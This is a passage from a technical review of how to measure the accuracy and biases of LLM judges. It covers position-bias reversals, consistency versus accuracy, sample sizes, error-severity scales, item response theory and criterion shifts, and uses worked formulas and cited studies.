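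Every lost correct choice became a tie rather than a wrong choice, which made the claim seem plausible. But the same pattern would appear if the long instruction about style made the judge attend less to the missing requirement, because the weaker evidence would put more trials inside an unchanged tie region.

A simple model shows that we can conclude little from the four percentages. Suppose the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of zero for equal answers and μ at a gap of one. The judge declares a tie when the evidence lies between −t and t. Under the original prompt, the 25.8% rate of false preferences gives t = 1.13, and the 94% rate of correct choices then gives μ = 2.69. Under the strict prompt, the judge is correct half the time, so μ equals t.

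The strict prompt produced no false preferences in 120 trials, which is compatible with a loss of discrimination, no change or a gain. If μ was still 2.69, the expected rate of false preferences would be 0.7%, or about one in the 120 trials. The true rate could also be as high as 3.1%, which would make μ only 2.16, a loss of about a fifth. If the true rate was 0.1%, μ would be 3.29.

The other measurements don't help much. Both prompts are at ceiling at a gap of five, and Usami and colleagues did not test gaps of two to four or identical answers under the strict prompt. Accuracy among trials without a tie was 100% with both prompts, but those trials have the strongest evidence.

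Settling the question requires plotting correct choices against false preferences for each prompt. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that when two judges use their default cutoffs, the one that reports more real differences can still be worse at every matched rate of false reports. It recommends asking for graded responses so the experimenter can vary the cutoff afterwards. For the Qwen-32B experiment, this would mean asking how much better one answer is and comparing the prompts at equal rates of false preference.

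#### Tests on benchmark items and code

The October version repeats the comparison on 102 new items from RewardBench 2, with both identical pairs and pairs in which one answer is labelled better. Two judge configurations each used a neutral and a strict prompt. In all four cases, the judge never preferred one of two identical answers. A judge that always declared a tie would do the same, so the test on labelled pairs is also needed. To pass it, a judge needed a lower confidence bound of at least 0.75 on its rate of choosing the better answer. Both configurations passed with the neutral prompt but failed with the strict one, with lower bounds of 0.539 and 0.745.

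Usami and colleagues tested two more configurations on the same items. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss passed the test on unequal answers but chose one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 items. Its true rate of such choices could be about 6%, so they did not certify the rate as low.

On a larger set of 485 items, one configuration passed both tests under both prompts. But with the strict prompt, it chose the labelled answer on only 58 (38%) of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

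The revision also includes a small experiment with code. The prompt included a third program next to the two that the judge had to compare, with an explanation that it could not win. With Qwen3.8 as the judge and the neutral prompt, correct ties between equivalent programs fell from 100% to 86%, while correct choices between a working program and a faulty one rose from 92% to 98%. A lower threshold for declaring a difference would produce both changes. But the third program also supplied information about the task, so it may have improved discrimination as well. The results for gpt-oss were perfect with and without the third program.

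### Why order reversals peak when the gap is near zero

An order reversal occurs when a judge chooses the same position after the two answers are swapped, and so contradicts itself about which answer is better. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 LLM judges in more than 150,000 evaluations and found that the quality gap strongly affected position bias, while the length of the prompt's components affected it only weakly. The quality gap's effect follows from how position bias combines with the evidence about which answer is better.

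Let D be the judge's evidence that answer A is better than answer B, and let b be the support an answer gains from coming first. If ties aren't allowed, the judge chooses A over B when D + b > 0 if A comes first, and when D − b > 0 if A comes second. Without internal noise, the verdicts from the two orders conflict exactly when D is between −b and b.

Now suppose that D varies across pairs with the same quality gap, with mean m and a standard deviation of 1. The share of reversals is

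Φ(b − m) − Φ(−b − m).

This is the part of the normal distribution that lies within b of zero. It is largest when the distribution is centred on zero, so reversals are most common at m = 0. With b = 0.5, the formula gives the following results.

| Mean evidence m | Reversals | Accuracy averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 50% |
| 1 | 24% | 81% |
| 2 | 6% | 96% |
| 3 | 1% | >99% |

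If the verdict also varies when the judge sees the same pair again, the Bradley–Terry model with an added constant for position, which Katoch and colleagues recommend for ranking language models, leads to a similar result. The judge chooses A with probability σ(Δ + b) when A comes first and σ(Δ − b) when it comes second, where Δ is the difference in quality on the model's scale. If the two trials are independent, the probability of conflicting verdicts simplifies to

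cosh b / (cosh b + cosh Δ), where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2.

Reversals are again most common at Δ = 0, because cosh Δ is smallest there. With no position bias, the reversal rate is 50% at a gap of 0, 39% at 1, 21% at 2 and 9% at 3.

Under the formula, independent random variation can't produce conflicting verdicts in more than 50% of pairs, so a clearly higher rate requires a position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports reversal rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when ties were not allowed. The 24% rate could in principle come from noise alone. Repeating some trials in the same order would show how much of it comes from noise.

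### Reversals on texts that people have rated

Brocai and Becker tested these predictions on 200 school texts from the CLEAR corpus, which teachers had compared for ease of reading, and 200 student essays from the ASAP 2.0 corpus, which people had graded from 1 to 6. Six LLM judges compared pairs of these texts, with each pair presented in both orders.

The table shows how often each judge chose the same text from a CLEAR pair in both presentation orders. Close pairs are the quarter with the smallest differences in human ratings, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column gives the rank correlation between the ranking derived from the judge's verdicts and the human ranking.

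| Judge | All pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Every judge was more consistent on far pairs. Ministral-3-3B chose the same essay in 65% of pairs with equal grades, 76% of pairs one grade apart and 94% of pairs at least two grades apart. This fits the theory, but the percentages don't form a psychometric function because they don't measure how often the judge chose the better essay.

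Across the 12 combinations of judge and corpus, a judge's consistency on far pairs predicted how well it recovered the human ranking (rank correlation 0.897). The correlation was 0.559 for consistency on all pairs and 0.245 for consistency on close pairs. Only the far-pair correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the 12 combinations involve only six judges, and Brocai and Becker did not test whether 0.897 is significantly higher than 0.559.

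Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which Δ is the log-odds of a verdict for the better text. With Δ = 0.2, the correct verdict is 1.2 times as likely as the wrong one, so reversing it hardly affects the fit. With Δ = 3, the correct verdict is 20 times as likely, so a mistake is strong evidence that the judge's scale differs from the human one. They also simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of comparisons, and those that disagreed mostly on pairs far apart in quality recovered the ranking less well.

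Gemma-3-4B is an extreme example. Its verdict reversed with the order of the texts on 91% of close pairs, far more than random variation could explain, and all its inconsistent verdicts on CLEAR favoured the text shown first. Even on far pairs, it was consistent only 46% of the time. A reversed pair counts as one correct verdict and one wrong one, so its accuracy there can't exceed 46% + 54%/2 = 73%. By the usual definition, it had not reached its threshold even in the easiest quarter of pairs. Its ranking was still almost as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, because reversals cancel when every pair appears in both orders and the remaining verdicts contained enough information to sort the texts.

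This defence of inconsistent judges applies to ranking many texts of widely varying quality. A developer comparing two similar answers relies on the judge's verdict on a close pair, and if that verdict reverses, the developer still does not know which answer is better.

### Consistency is not accuracy

A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, however often it is wrong. The same is true of a standard reward model, even one that ranks 39 of every 100 pairs incorrectly. When ties aren't allowed, accuracy averaged over both orders is

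share correct in both orders + ½ × share reversed.

A reversal rate r therefore only limits accuracy to between r/2 and 1 − r/2. The experimenter needs to know the correct answers to find where a judge's accuracy falls in this range.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data to separate the two. Four small language models chose the more relevant of two search passages, which people had graded from 0 to 3. The first three columns of results show the paper's figures for queries from 2019, and the last column is calculated from them.

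| Judge | Correct in both orders | Reversed | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 74% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 73% |

Llama reversed its verdict much less often than Qwen, but their average accuracy was almost the same. Llama was more consistent partly because it sometimes made the same wrong choice in both orders.

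Yu and colleagues treat a reversal as a tie and conclude that these judges mostly fail to detect the quality gap. Reversals became more common when the relevance grades were closer, but nearly a third of pairs still reversed when one passage had the top grade for its query and the other was not relevant. A strong position bias could cause this even if the judge did detect the difference, because a reversal only requires D to be smaller than b. The model's confidence can't identify these cases either. In about three quarters of the reversed pairs, the model assigned more than 95% probability to each of its two contradictory choices.

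Measured accuracy also depends on how the experimenter counts reversals. Qwen's accuracy is 51% if reversals count as failures, 73% if they count as half correct, and 93% if the experimenter excludes them. The 75% accuracy threshold could therefore fall at three different quality gaps for the same verdicts.

Repeating a trial in the same order measures another kind of consistency, called test–retest reliability. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of all judges, at 0.992, but also one of the strongest position biases. It had the third-lowest agreement with the correct answers on the JudgeBench benchmark. High test–retest reliability shows that the judge has little internal noise, so its mistakes will recur.

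Consistency can still be a useful sign of accuracy in some comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 between order consistency and accuracy on two benchmarks across thirteen judges. These correlations are stronger than the one in Brocai and Becker's study, which measured a different outcome. A reversal directly lowers accuracy on individual pairs, but reversals largely cancel out in a ranking of many texts.

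### How many comparisons does a small difference require?

Reversals also make a comparison between two systems less informative. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) examines seven comparisons between versions of a language model that Zhang and Fan had adapted for teaching computer science in Chinese. An LLM judge compared the versions' answers to each prompt in both orders. It reversed 11.8% to 12.5% of its verdicts when one version won 69% to 75% of the decisive pairs, and 14.6% to 21.5% when the split was between 50% and 55%. The trend agrees with theory, but the correlation of −0.60 between gap and reversal rate comes from only seven comparisons and isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16).

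If the experimenter drops ties and reversals, a share η of the prompts contributes nothing. To detect a win rate of 0.5 + δ among the remaining pairs with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the approximate number of prompts is

N = [(0.98 + 0.84√(0.25 − δ²))/δ]² / (1 − η).

For a win rate of 55%, δ is 0.05 and the squared term is about 783. If 20% of prompts are indecisive (η = 0.2), the experimenter needs 783/0.8 ≈ 979 prompts, each judged twice. An exact calculation by Zhang and Fan gives 983. Halving δ roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, while raising η from 10% to 20% increases it by only an eighth.

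With 144 prompts, Zhang and Fan could reliably detect only win rates of about 63% or more. They kept the older version of their model after one comparison of this size, in which the judge's verdicts split 61 to 61. But on 1,359 multiple-choice questions, the rejected version scored 70.8% and the older one 67.9%, a statistically significant difference. The judge may not have been wrong, since the questions tested factual knowledge and the judge compared written explanations. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate was roughly 41% to 59%, so the even split was weak evidence that the two versions were equally good.

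This minimum detectable difference depends on the number of prompts and is not a property of the judge. A judge that is right 55% of the time on a certain kind of error is far below its 75% threshold, yet with enough new pairs it can still show which of two systems makes that error more often. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) separates the two sources of uncertainty for a leaderboard. Between two and seven of nine neighbouring pairs of models were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because of the limited sample of prompts. Random variation in the judge's verdicts added at most one more pair.

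### A gap between systems is not a gap between answers

Zhang and Fan measured the gap between two systems, as many studies of judges do. The better system sometimes gives the worse answer, so plotting the judge's accuracy against this gap doesn't directly show how accuracy changes with the quality gap between answers.

Suppose that system A's answers are better than system B's by 0.5 on average, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 1 across questions. B then gives the better answer to 31% of questions, so a perfect judge would prefer A's answer in only 69% of cases. That figure would rise with the average difference, reaching 75% at 0.67. The resulting curve looks like a psychometric function with a threshold, but since this judge never makes a mistake, the curve describes how much the answers vary.

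Conversely, two answers from the same model can differ greatly in quality, since one may be correct and the other incorrect. Feng and colleagues collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, while in the hard set Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard set, and even the best contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. However, some pairs in the hard set may have had large quality gaps.

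Feng and colleagues checked the difficulty of the sets in two ways. People took 10.4 minutes on average to compare a pair from the hard set and 7.3 minutes for a pair from the easy set. A reward model's scores also varied less relative to their mean in the hard set. The second check is weaker because reward scores usually have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change this ratio without changing the margin between any two responses.

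An older study of mathematical problems shows how misleading the gap between systems can be. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had LLM judges assess pairs of solutions and decide whether both, one or neither was correct. They then selected the pairs with exactly one correct solution, so on the simplest scale, right or wrong, the quality gap was the same in every pair. Yet the judges' accuracy depended strongly on which model had written the correct solution. When it was the much better model, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was sometimes almost 100%. When it was the weaker model, accuracy was often below 20%. The difference between the two models' general performance explained more than 78% of the variation.

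Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favour stronger models, perhaps because of their writing style. They support this by showing that simple linguistic features can predict 70% to 75% of the judges' decisions. Selection could also explain the result, because questions that the stronger model gets wrong and the weaker one gets right are unusual, and the judge may make the same mistake as the stronger model. The judges could also answer that both solutions or neither were correct, so an accuracy below 20% doesn't mean that they chose the stronger model's solution in all the remaining cases.

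Either explanation would distort a curve plotted against the gap between systems. If judges recognise a strong model's style, accuracy will rise with that gap even when the errors stay the same size. An experimenter can avoid this by having the same system write both answers and changing only the error, or by having people rate each answer individually, as Brocai and Becker did.

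## Can the size of an error be put on one scale?

A threshold is a point on a scale. In vision experiments, the scale can be a physical quantity such as light intensity, which a meter measures regardless of the observer and the experimenter can adjust continuously. No instrument measures how wrong an answer is, so the experimenter has to construct a scale, and the threshold will depend on that choice.

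The possible errors in the office notice are hard to put on one scale because they differ in kind. There is no obvious way to compare the size of a wrong date with that of missing parking arrangements. Errors also interact. Omitting both the new address and the contact person's name does more harm than the sum of omitting each alone, because staff who lack only the address can ask the contact person, and staff who lack only the name can still find the building. An error can also be serious but hard to spot, such as one wrong digit in the date.

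### Severity and subtlety

Severity is how much an error matters, and subtlety is how hard the error is to notice. A wrong digit in the date is severe and subtle, while a stray line of symbols at the end of the notice is obvious and nearly harmless.

An error's severity and its subtlety are different scales, and either can be the horizontal axis of the curve. If the axis is severity, the curve shows how much harm gets past the judge, but accuracy need not rise with severity, because the worse errors may be harder to see. Accuracy should fall as errors get subtler. But if the experimenter defines subtlety by how often judges miss an error, accuracy has to fall, so the curve provides little information.

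An experimenter can vary severity alone by making the same small edit in two places. A changed digit in the date of the move and a changed digit in the notice's filing number should be about equally visible, but only the wrong date sends people to the office on the wrong day.

### Do people and models agree on severity?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 people and four language models to rate the quality of Chinese descriptions of photographs from 0 to 100. Each description had one error, in a person's gender or age or in the colour or type of their clothing. Annotators made each error by changing a single character, for example turning a man in a yellow shirt into a woman in a yellow shirt or a man in a purple one. Raters saw the faulty description with either the photograph or a correct description. Eight photographs,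 four kinds of error and two conditions gave 64 stimuli.

The table shows mean ratings, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical models. A lower rating means a more severe error.

| Error | People: text | People: photo | GPT-4o: text | GPT-4o: photo | Doubao: text | Doubao: photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 26 | 25 | 70 | 37 | 44 | 25 |
| Colour | 38 | 33 | 79 | 48 | 62 | 29 |
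| Age | 51 | 53 | 78 | 46 | 66 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 59 | 53 | 87 | 59 | 70 | 35 |

Every error changed one character, yet people's ratings differed by up to 34 points, so the size of an edit is a poor measure of severity.

People considered gender errors the most severe, followed by colour, age and clothing type. They rated colour errors 16 points worse than age errors. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, which read only text, rated age errors 1 to 4 points worse than colour errors. That difference was not statistically significant, so these models did not clearly reverse the human order, but they failed to distinguish the two kinds of error as people did. ByteDance's Doubao matched the human order in the text condition, but many of its differences were too small to be significant.

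Sun and colleagues suggest that the models lack the human brain's specialised processing of colour, but their experiment did not test this. People's ranking of the errors also varies between studies. In a 2020 study with a similar design, people rated colour errors as the most severe, followed by gender, clothing type and age. That study recruited participants online and showed them a correct description along with the photograph.

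A model's ratings can correlate strongly with people's even if the model misjudges the severity of one kind of error. DeepSeek-V3's ratings had the highest linear correlation with people's in the text condition (0.78), but unlike people, it didn't treat colour errors as worse than age errors.

People also responded faster to gender and colour errors than to the other two kinds, so the errors they rated as more severe may have been easier to spot. These ratings can't separate how severe an error is from how easy it is to spot.

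### Can a model's ratings serve as the axis?

GPT-4o rated the same gender errors at 37 with the photograph and 70 with a correct description. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found similarly large differences between judges. In educational measurement, a rater's "severity" means a general tendency to give low scores, not the gravity of an error.

Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on the 0–1,000 scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores were still similar, at 0.47 to 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. On four sets of English essays, the spread between judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the average scores of two trained people differed by at most 1%.

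If a judge scores every answer 100 points too low, the drop from a sound answer to a flawed one is still correct. Compressing the scale is a more serious problem for measuring errors because it shrinks that drop. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them.

Sunkavalli warns that regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Human scores contain random error, and very high scores tend to overstate an essay's true quality. Suppose the average score is 600 and real differences in quality account for 60% of the variance in human scores. Essays with a human score of 800 then have a true quality of about 720 on average. A perfect judge would give them an average of about 720 and appear about 80 points too harsh.

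The English essays allowed a fairer test because two people had scored each one independently. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's, so random errors in the comparison scores had not influenced the grouping. All 11 judges in this part of the study compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays. There was no compression on the third set, and on the fourth the judges typically spread their scores out more than people did. Compression is therefore real, but it depends on the essays and the rubric, and the figures for the Portuguese essays probably exaggerate it.

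Scores can also shift when a developer updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. An experimenter who measures an error's size by how much it lowers a model's rating should therefore use the same release to rate both the sound answer and the flawed one.

A judge should probably rate severity and subtlety in separate calls, too. When a judge scored five aspects of an essay at once, a general impression influenced all the scores. Scoring each aspect separately roughly halved this effect.

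### Does a subtlety rating predict difficulty?

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs of short answers to questions in fields such as medicine, law and maths. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers by inventing a fact, reversing a logical relationship, overstating a claim or omitting an essential condition. A separate call to GPT-4o then rated the subtlety of each error from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that detecting it required expertise in the field. If the rating was below 4, GPT-4o wrote a new version, up to three times.

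The rank correlation between this rating and judge difficulty was −0.115. The paper doesn't explain the negative sign. It means that judges detected the errors rated as subtler slightly more often if difficulty is the share of wrong verdicts, or slightly less often if it is the share of correct verdicts. Either way, the rating accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the rankings.

This weak correlation doesn't prove that such ratings are useless. Because of the rewriting, 79% of the errors were rated 4 or 5, and a rating that hardly varies can't predict much. Most judges were also more than 90% accurate on most kinds of error, which left few mistakes to predict.

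Changing which model writes the errors gives stronger evidence against a single scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers for 200 of the items, following the same instructions. GPT-4o rated these errors as about equally subtle (an average of 3.88, against 3.82 for the original set), but all seven judges were less accurate on them. Accuracy on invented facts fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Two experimenters could therefore use the same subtlety scale and get very different thresholds for the same judge, just because different models wrote the errors. Comparisons between judges were more stable, and the ranking of the seven judges on invented facts was the same in both sets.

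Differences between kinds of error pose a deeper problem. The table shows the accuracy of two of the judges on the original set.

| Judge | Invented facts | Omitted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 95% |

Omitted conditions were easier than invented facts for some judges and harder for others. If both kinds of error lay on one scale of size, and accuracy rose with size, the same kind would be easier for every judge. The ranking of all seven judges on omitted conditions was almost the reverse of their ranking on invented facts (rank correlation −0.86).

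A bias towards longer answers might explain the reversal even if errors do fall on a single scale. Omitting a condition tends to shorten the flawed answer, and inventing a fact tends to lengthen it. A judge that prefers longer answers would do well on omissions without noticing what was missing. GPT-4o-mini was the judge most easily misled by length. When GPT-4o padded the flawed answers to twice their length, GPT-4o-mini was right on both the plain and the padded pair in 51% of cases, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Matching the lengths of the answers in each pair would test this explanation.

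### Counting errors

An experimenter can count errors without collecting ratings. In a nested series, such as the requirement ladder of Usami and colleagues, the answer with more errors is worse, provided an extra error doesn't cancel out an earlier one. In some artificial tasks, the experimenter can go further and calculate the strength of the evidence, as the next section describes.

Counting the errors in each answer puts the answers in order, but the steps between counts are not equal. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed short answers to science questions from checklists of ten points, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked 180 answers against these lists. It rejected 0.1% of the points that were present and accepted 10.4% of those that were missing. Five of the 130 checklist points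 accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes. One missing point can therefore be much harder to notice than another, so an experimenter should vary which point is removed first. Otherwise, a count of one would always refer to the same omission.

A number that ranks errors made in one way may be meaningless for errors made in another. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages answers in five ways, each at a "severity" of 0.3 and 0.6. For truncation, 0.3 means deleting the last 30% of the sentences, while for shuffling it is the probability of moving a sentence. For padding, the published formula adds s(0.5 + s) repeated sentences, rounded up, where s is the severity. Taken literally, this adds one sentence at both levels. The paper tested one judge and combined its results for the two levels, so they don't show whether the judge detected the greater damage more easily.

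### Estimating the spacing from comparisons of differences

Maximum likelihood difference scaling can estimate how far apart the steps are. Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang introduced the method in 2003 for differences that an observer can easily see. The observer looks at two pairs of stimuli and decides which pair has the larger difference. The method then finds the scale values that make these choices most probable.

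In the model behind it, each stimulus has a scale value ψ, and the observer's comparison includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The probability of choosing the pair (c, d) over the pair (a, b) is

Φ((|ψ_d − ψ_c| − |ψ_b − ψ_a|)/σ).

The choices reveal only relative distances, so the experimenter sets the lowest scale value to 0 and the highest to 1.

Take four versions of the office notice. A is complete, B omits the opening hours, C also omits the parking arrangements, and D also omits the contact name. Suppose that people compare the differences in many such sets, with these results:

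| Larger difference | Smaller difference | Share of choices for the larger | Gap between the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | B to C | 84% | 1σ |
| B to C | C to D | 69% | 0.5σ |
| B to D | A to B | 84% | 1σ |

If the distance from C to D is x, the distance from B to C is x + 0.5σ and the distance from A to B is x + 1.5σ. The distance from B to D is then 2x + 0.5σ, which exceeds the distance from A to B by x − σ. In the last row of the table, this difference is 1σ, so x = 2σ. The distance from A to D is then 8σ, and since this must equal 1, σ is 0.125. The four notices lie at 0, 0.44, 0.75 and 1.

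On this scale, the first omission accounts for 44% of the total difference and the third for 25%, whereas counting omissions would give each a third. If the scale is right, the difference from A to B should be judged larger than the difference from C to D in 93% of choices, which the experimenter can check. Real data would include more comparisons than unknowns, and maximum likelihood would find the scale values that make the observed choices most probable.

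Maloney and Yang also describe a way to test whether a single scale fits. Suppose an observer judges the step from A to B to be larger than the step from P to Q, and the step from B to C to be larger than the step from Q to R. On a single scale, the step from A to C must be larger than the step from P to R. Judgments that compare different kinds of errors could violate this rule.

The resulting scale reflects the judgments of whoever made the comparisons. If people made them, the experimenter can plot a judge's accuracy against the size of the differences as people see them. The method doesn't settle whether size means severity or subtlety, so the instructions need to specify which one people should compare.

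### Item response theory

Item response theory uses the judges' responses to estimate the properties of the answers and the judges together. It comes from educational testing, where it uses one set of exam results to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a version called the graded response model to the ratings of seven LLM judges. It gives the probability that a judge rates an answer at k or higher as

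P(Y ≥ k) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k))),

where Y is the rating, θ is the quality of the answer, α is the judge's discrimination, and β_k is the cut point for a rating of k. They gave each judge four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version had its own α and cut points, but the quality of an answer stayed the same across versions.

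The parameters correspond closely to those of signal detection theory. Each cut point β_k is a criterion, and the spread of the noise in the judge's impression is proportional to 1/α. A larger α therefore means less noise and a steeper curve, with a slope of α/4 at the cut point.

For example, consider how often a judge gives at least 4 out of 5 to a good answer (θ = 1) and to a mediocre one (θ = 0):

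| Judge | Good answer | Mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β₄ = 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Stricter criterion: α = 2, β₄ = 1 | 50% | 12% |
| Lower discrimination: α = 1, β₄ = 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

Moving the cut point lowers both percentages but leaves the difference between their log-odds at 2. Halving α reduces that difference to 1.

#### The breadth ratio

Choi and colleagues compare judges with people by calculating a breadth ratio. They take the median θ of the answers a judge gave its highest rating, subtract the median θ of those it gave its lowest, and divide the difference by the same quantity for human ratings. The ratio exceeded 1 in 136 of 140 combinations of judge and rating task, and the highest value was 4.40, for GPT-4o's ratings of the visual quality of edited images.

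Choi and colleagues call a judge "hypersensitive" if the ratio is below 1 and "insensitive" if it is above 1. The ratio doesn't measure a threshold for noticing errors, although these labels suggest low and high thresholds. A ratio of 2 means the answers with the judge's highest and lowest ratings are twice as far apart on its estimated quality scale as the corresponding answers are on the human one.

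The ratio also depends on how often each rater uses the ends of the scale. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed, and a judge and a person both rank the answers perfectly. The judge gives the highest rating to the top 10% and the lowest to the bottom 10%, while the person gives them to the top and bottom 25%. The median quality of the highest-rated answers is then 3.29 standard deviations above that of the lowest-rated answers for the judge and 2.30 for the person, so the ratio is 1.43 even though they discriminate equally well.

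#### Reliability depends on the answers

Choi and colleagues also estimate reliability, the share of the variation in θ that reflects real differences in quality rather than uncertainty. They interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this figure depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a related reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72%, only because the range of answers changed. On the real checklists, the statistic was 0.522 for Claude Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A judge tested only on answers of similar quality could therefore look incapable even if it made few mistakes.

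### When all the judges are wrong

Item response models also exist for pairwise judging. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, model the log-odds that judge j prefers answer A in pair i as

a_j q_i + b_j,

plus noise and adjustments for changes in the order of the answers or in the rubric. Here q_i is the strength of the preference for A that the judges share, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to it, and b_j is the judge's general tendency to choose A. The slope therefore comes from a_j, and the judge is undecided at q_i = −b_j/a_j, which makes b_j a measure of bias.

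Ba and colleagues stress that q_i measures the panel's consensus, not correctness, which makes it a problematic horizontal axis for a psychometric function. If all the judges prefer longer answers and the flawed answer is longer, the model will estimate a strong preference for the flawed answer. An error that no judge notices will have a strength near zero. A judge that repeatedly notices errors the others miss will have a low a_j because it does not follow the consensus, so the best judge on the panel may look like the worst.

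Shared mistakes are common. A panel's majority verdict differed from the human preference in 34% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena and from the correct answer on 23% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge preferred A, but the human label was B.

Ba and colleagues developed a risk score to flag such cases. For Chatbot Arena, it combines the panel's uncertainty, how much each judge differs from the others, and the effect of swapping the answers. A wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a correct one in about 70% of random pairings, compared with 67% for the best of four simpler measures. The score also outperformed the simpler measures when at least 80% of the judges agreed. It can help people decide which verdicts to check, but it misses mistakes that all the judges make confidently under every condition tested.

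An experimenter therefore needs some pairs with errors of known size, such as answers built from Zhu's checklists. If the estimated preference for the sound answer grows with the number of missing points, the model's scale at least tracks real errors of that kind. The estimated strengths can then help choose which pair to show next, as in adaptive methods. If the preference doesn't grow, or favours the flawed answer, the judges are responding to something else, even if they agree with each other.

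## What moves a judge's criterion, and does sensitivity stay the same?

A developer can make a judge more or less ready to report errors by rewording its prompt, changing its sampling temperature, showing it an explanation along with the answer, or altering its internal activations. Each of these might also change how well the judge discriminates. Usami and colleagues first concluded that their strict prompt hadn't changed discrimination, but withdrew that conclusion because they couldn't tell. Other researchers have since moved the criterion in many models, but few of their experiments can show that sensitivity stayed the same.

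### Testing for unchanged sensitivity

A non-significant difference in d′ doesn't show that d′ is unchanged, because a small experiment can miss a large change. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25% on 50 answers of each kind. Its d′ is 1.35, with a standard error of 0.27. If the experimenter tries a new prompt on another 50 of each, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.39. The experiment would miss a real one-third drop in d′ about four times in five.

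An equivalence test requires evidence that d′ stayed nearly the same, instead of assuming no change by default. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest change in d′ that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check that d′ has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin. If the interval includes zero but extends past the margin, the result is inconclusive.

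With a margin of 0.2, the experiment in the example could never succeed, because its 90% interval extends 0.63 on either side of the estimate. The experimenter would need about 1,600 sound and 1,600 flawed answers under each prompt for an 80% chance of success when the true d′ hasn't changed. Using the same answers under both prompts lowers this number, because much of the item noise then cancels.

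A margin alone is not enough to show that sensitivity stayed the same. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a vision-language model that assesses building damage, classifies a change as a pure criterion shift if the estimate of d′ moves by at most 0.10 and the estimate of c moves by more than 0.10. In the 50-answer example, the condition on d′ would accept 20% of prompts that leave d′ unchanged and 12% of prompts that lower it by 0.4, so it would barely distinguish them.

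### Temperature

A language model gives each possible next token i a score z_i and picks it with probability exp(z_i/T)/Σ exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2, the model picks the higher-scoring one 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Temperature therefore changes how the model turns scores into responses but not the scores. Cacioli compared changing the temperature to changing the payoffs in a human experiment, which moves a person's criterion without affecting what they perceive.

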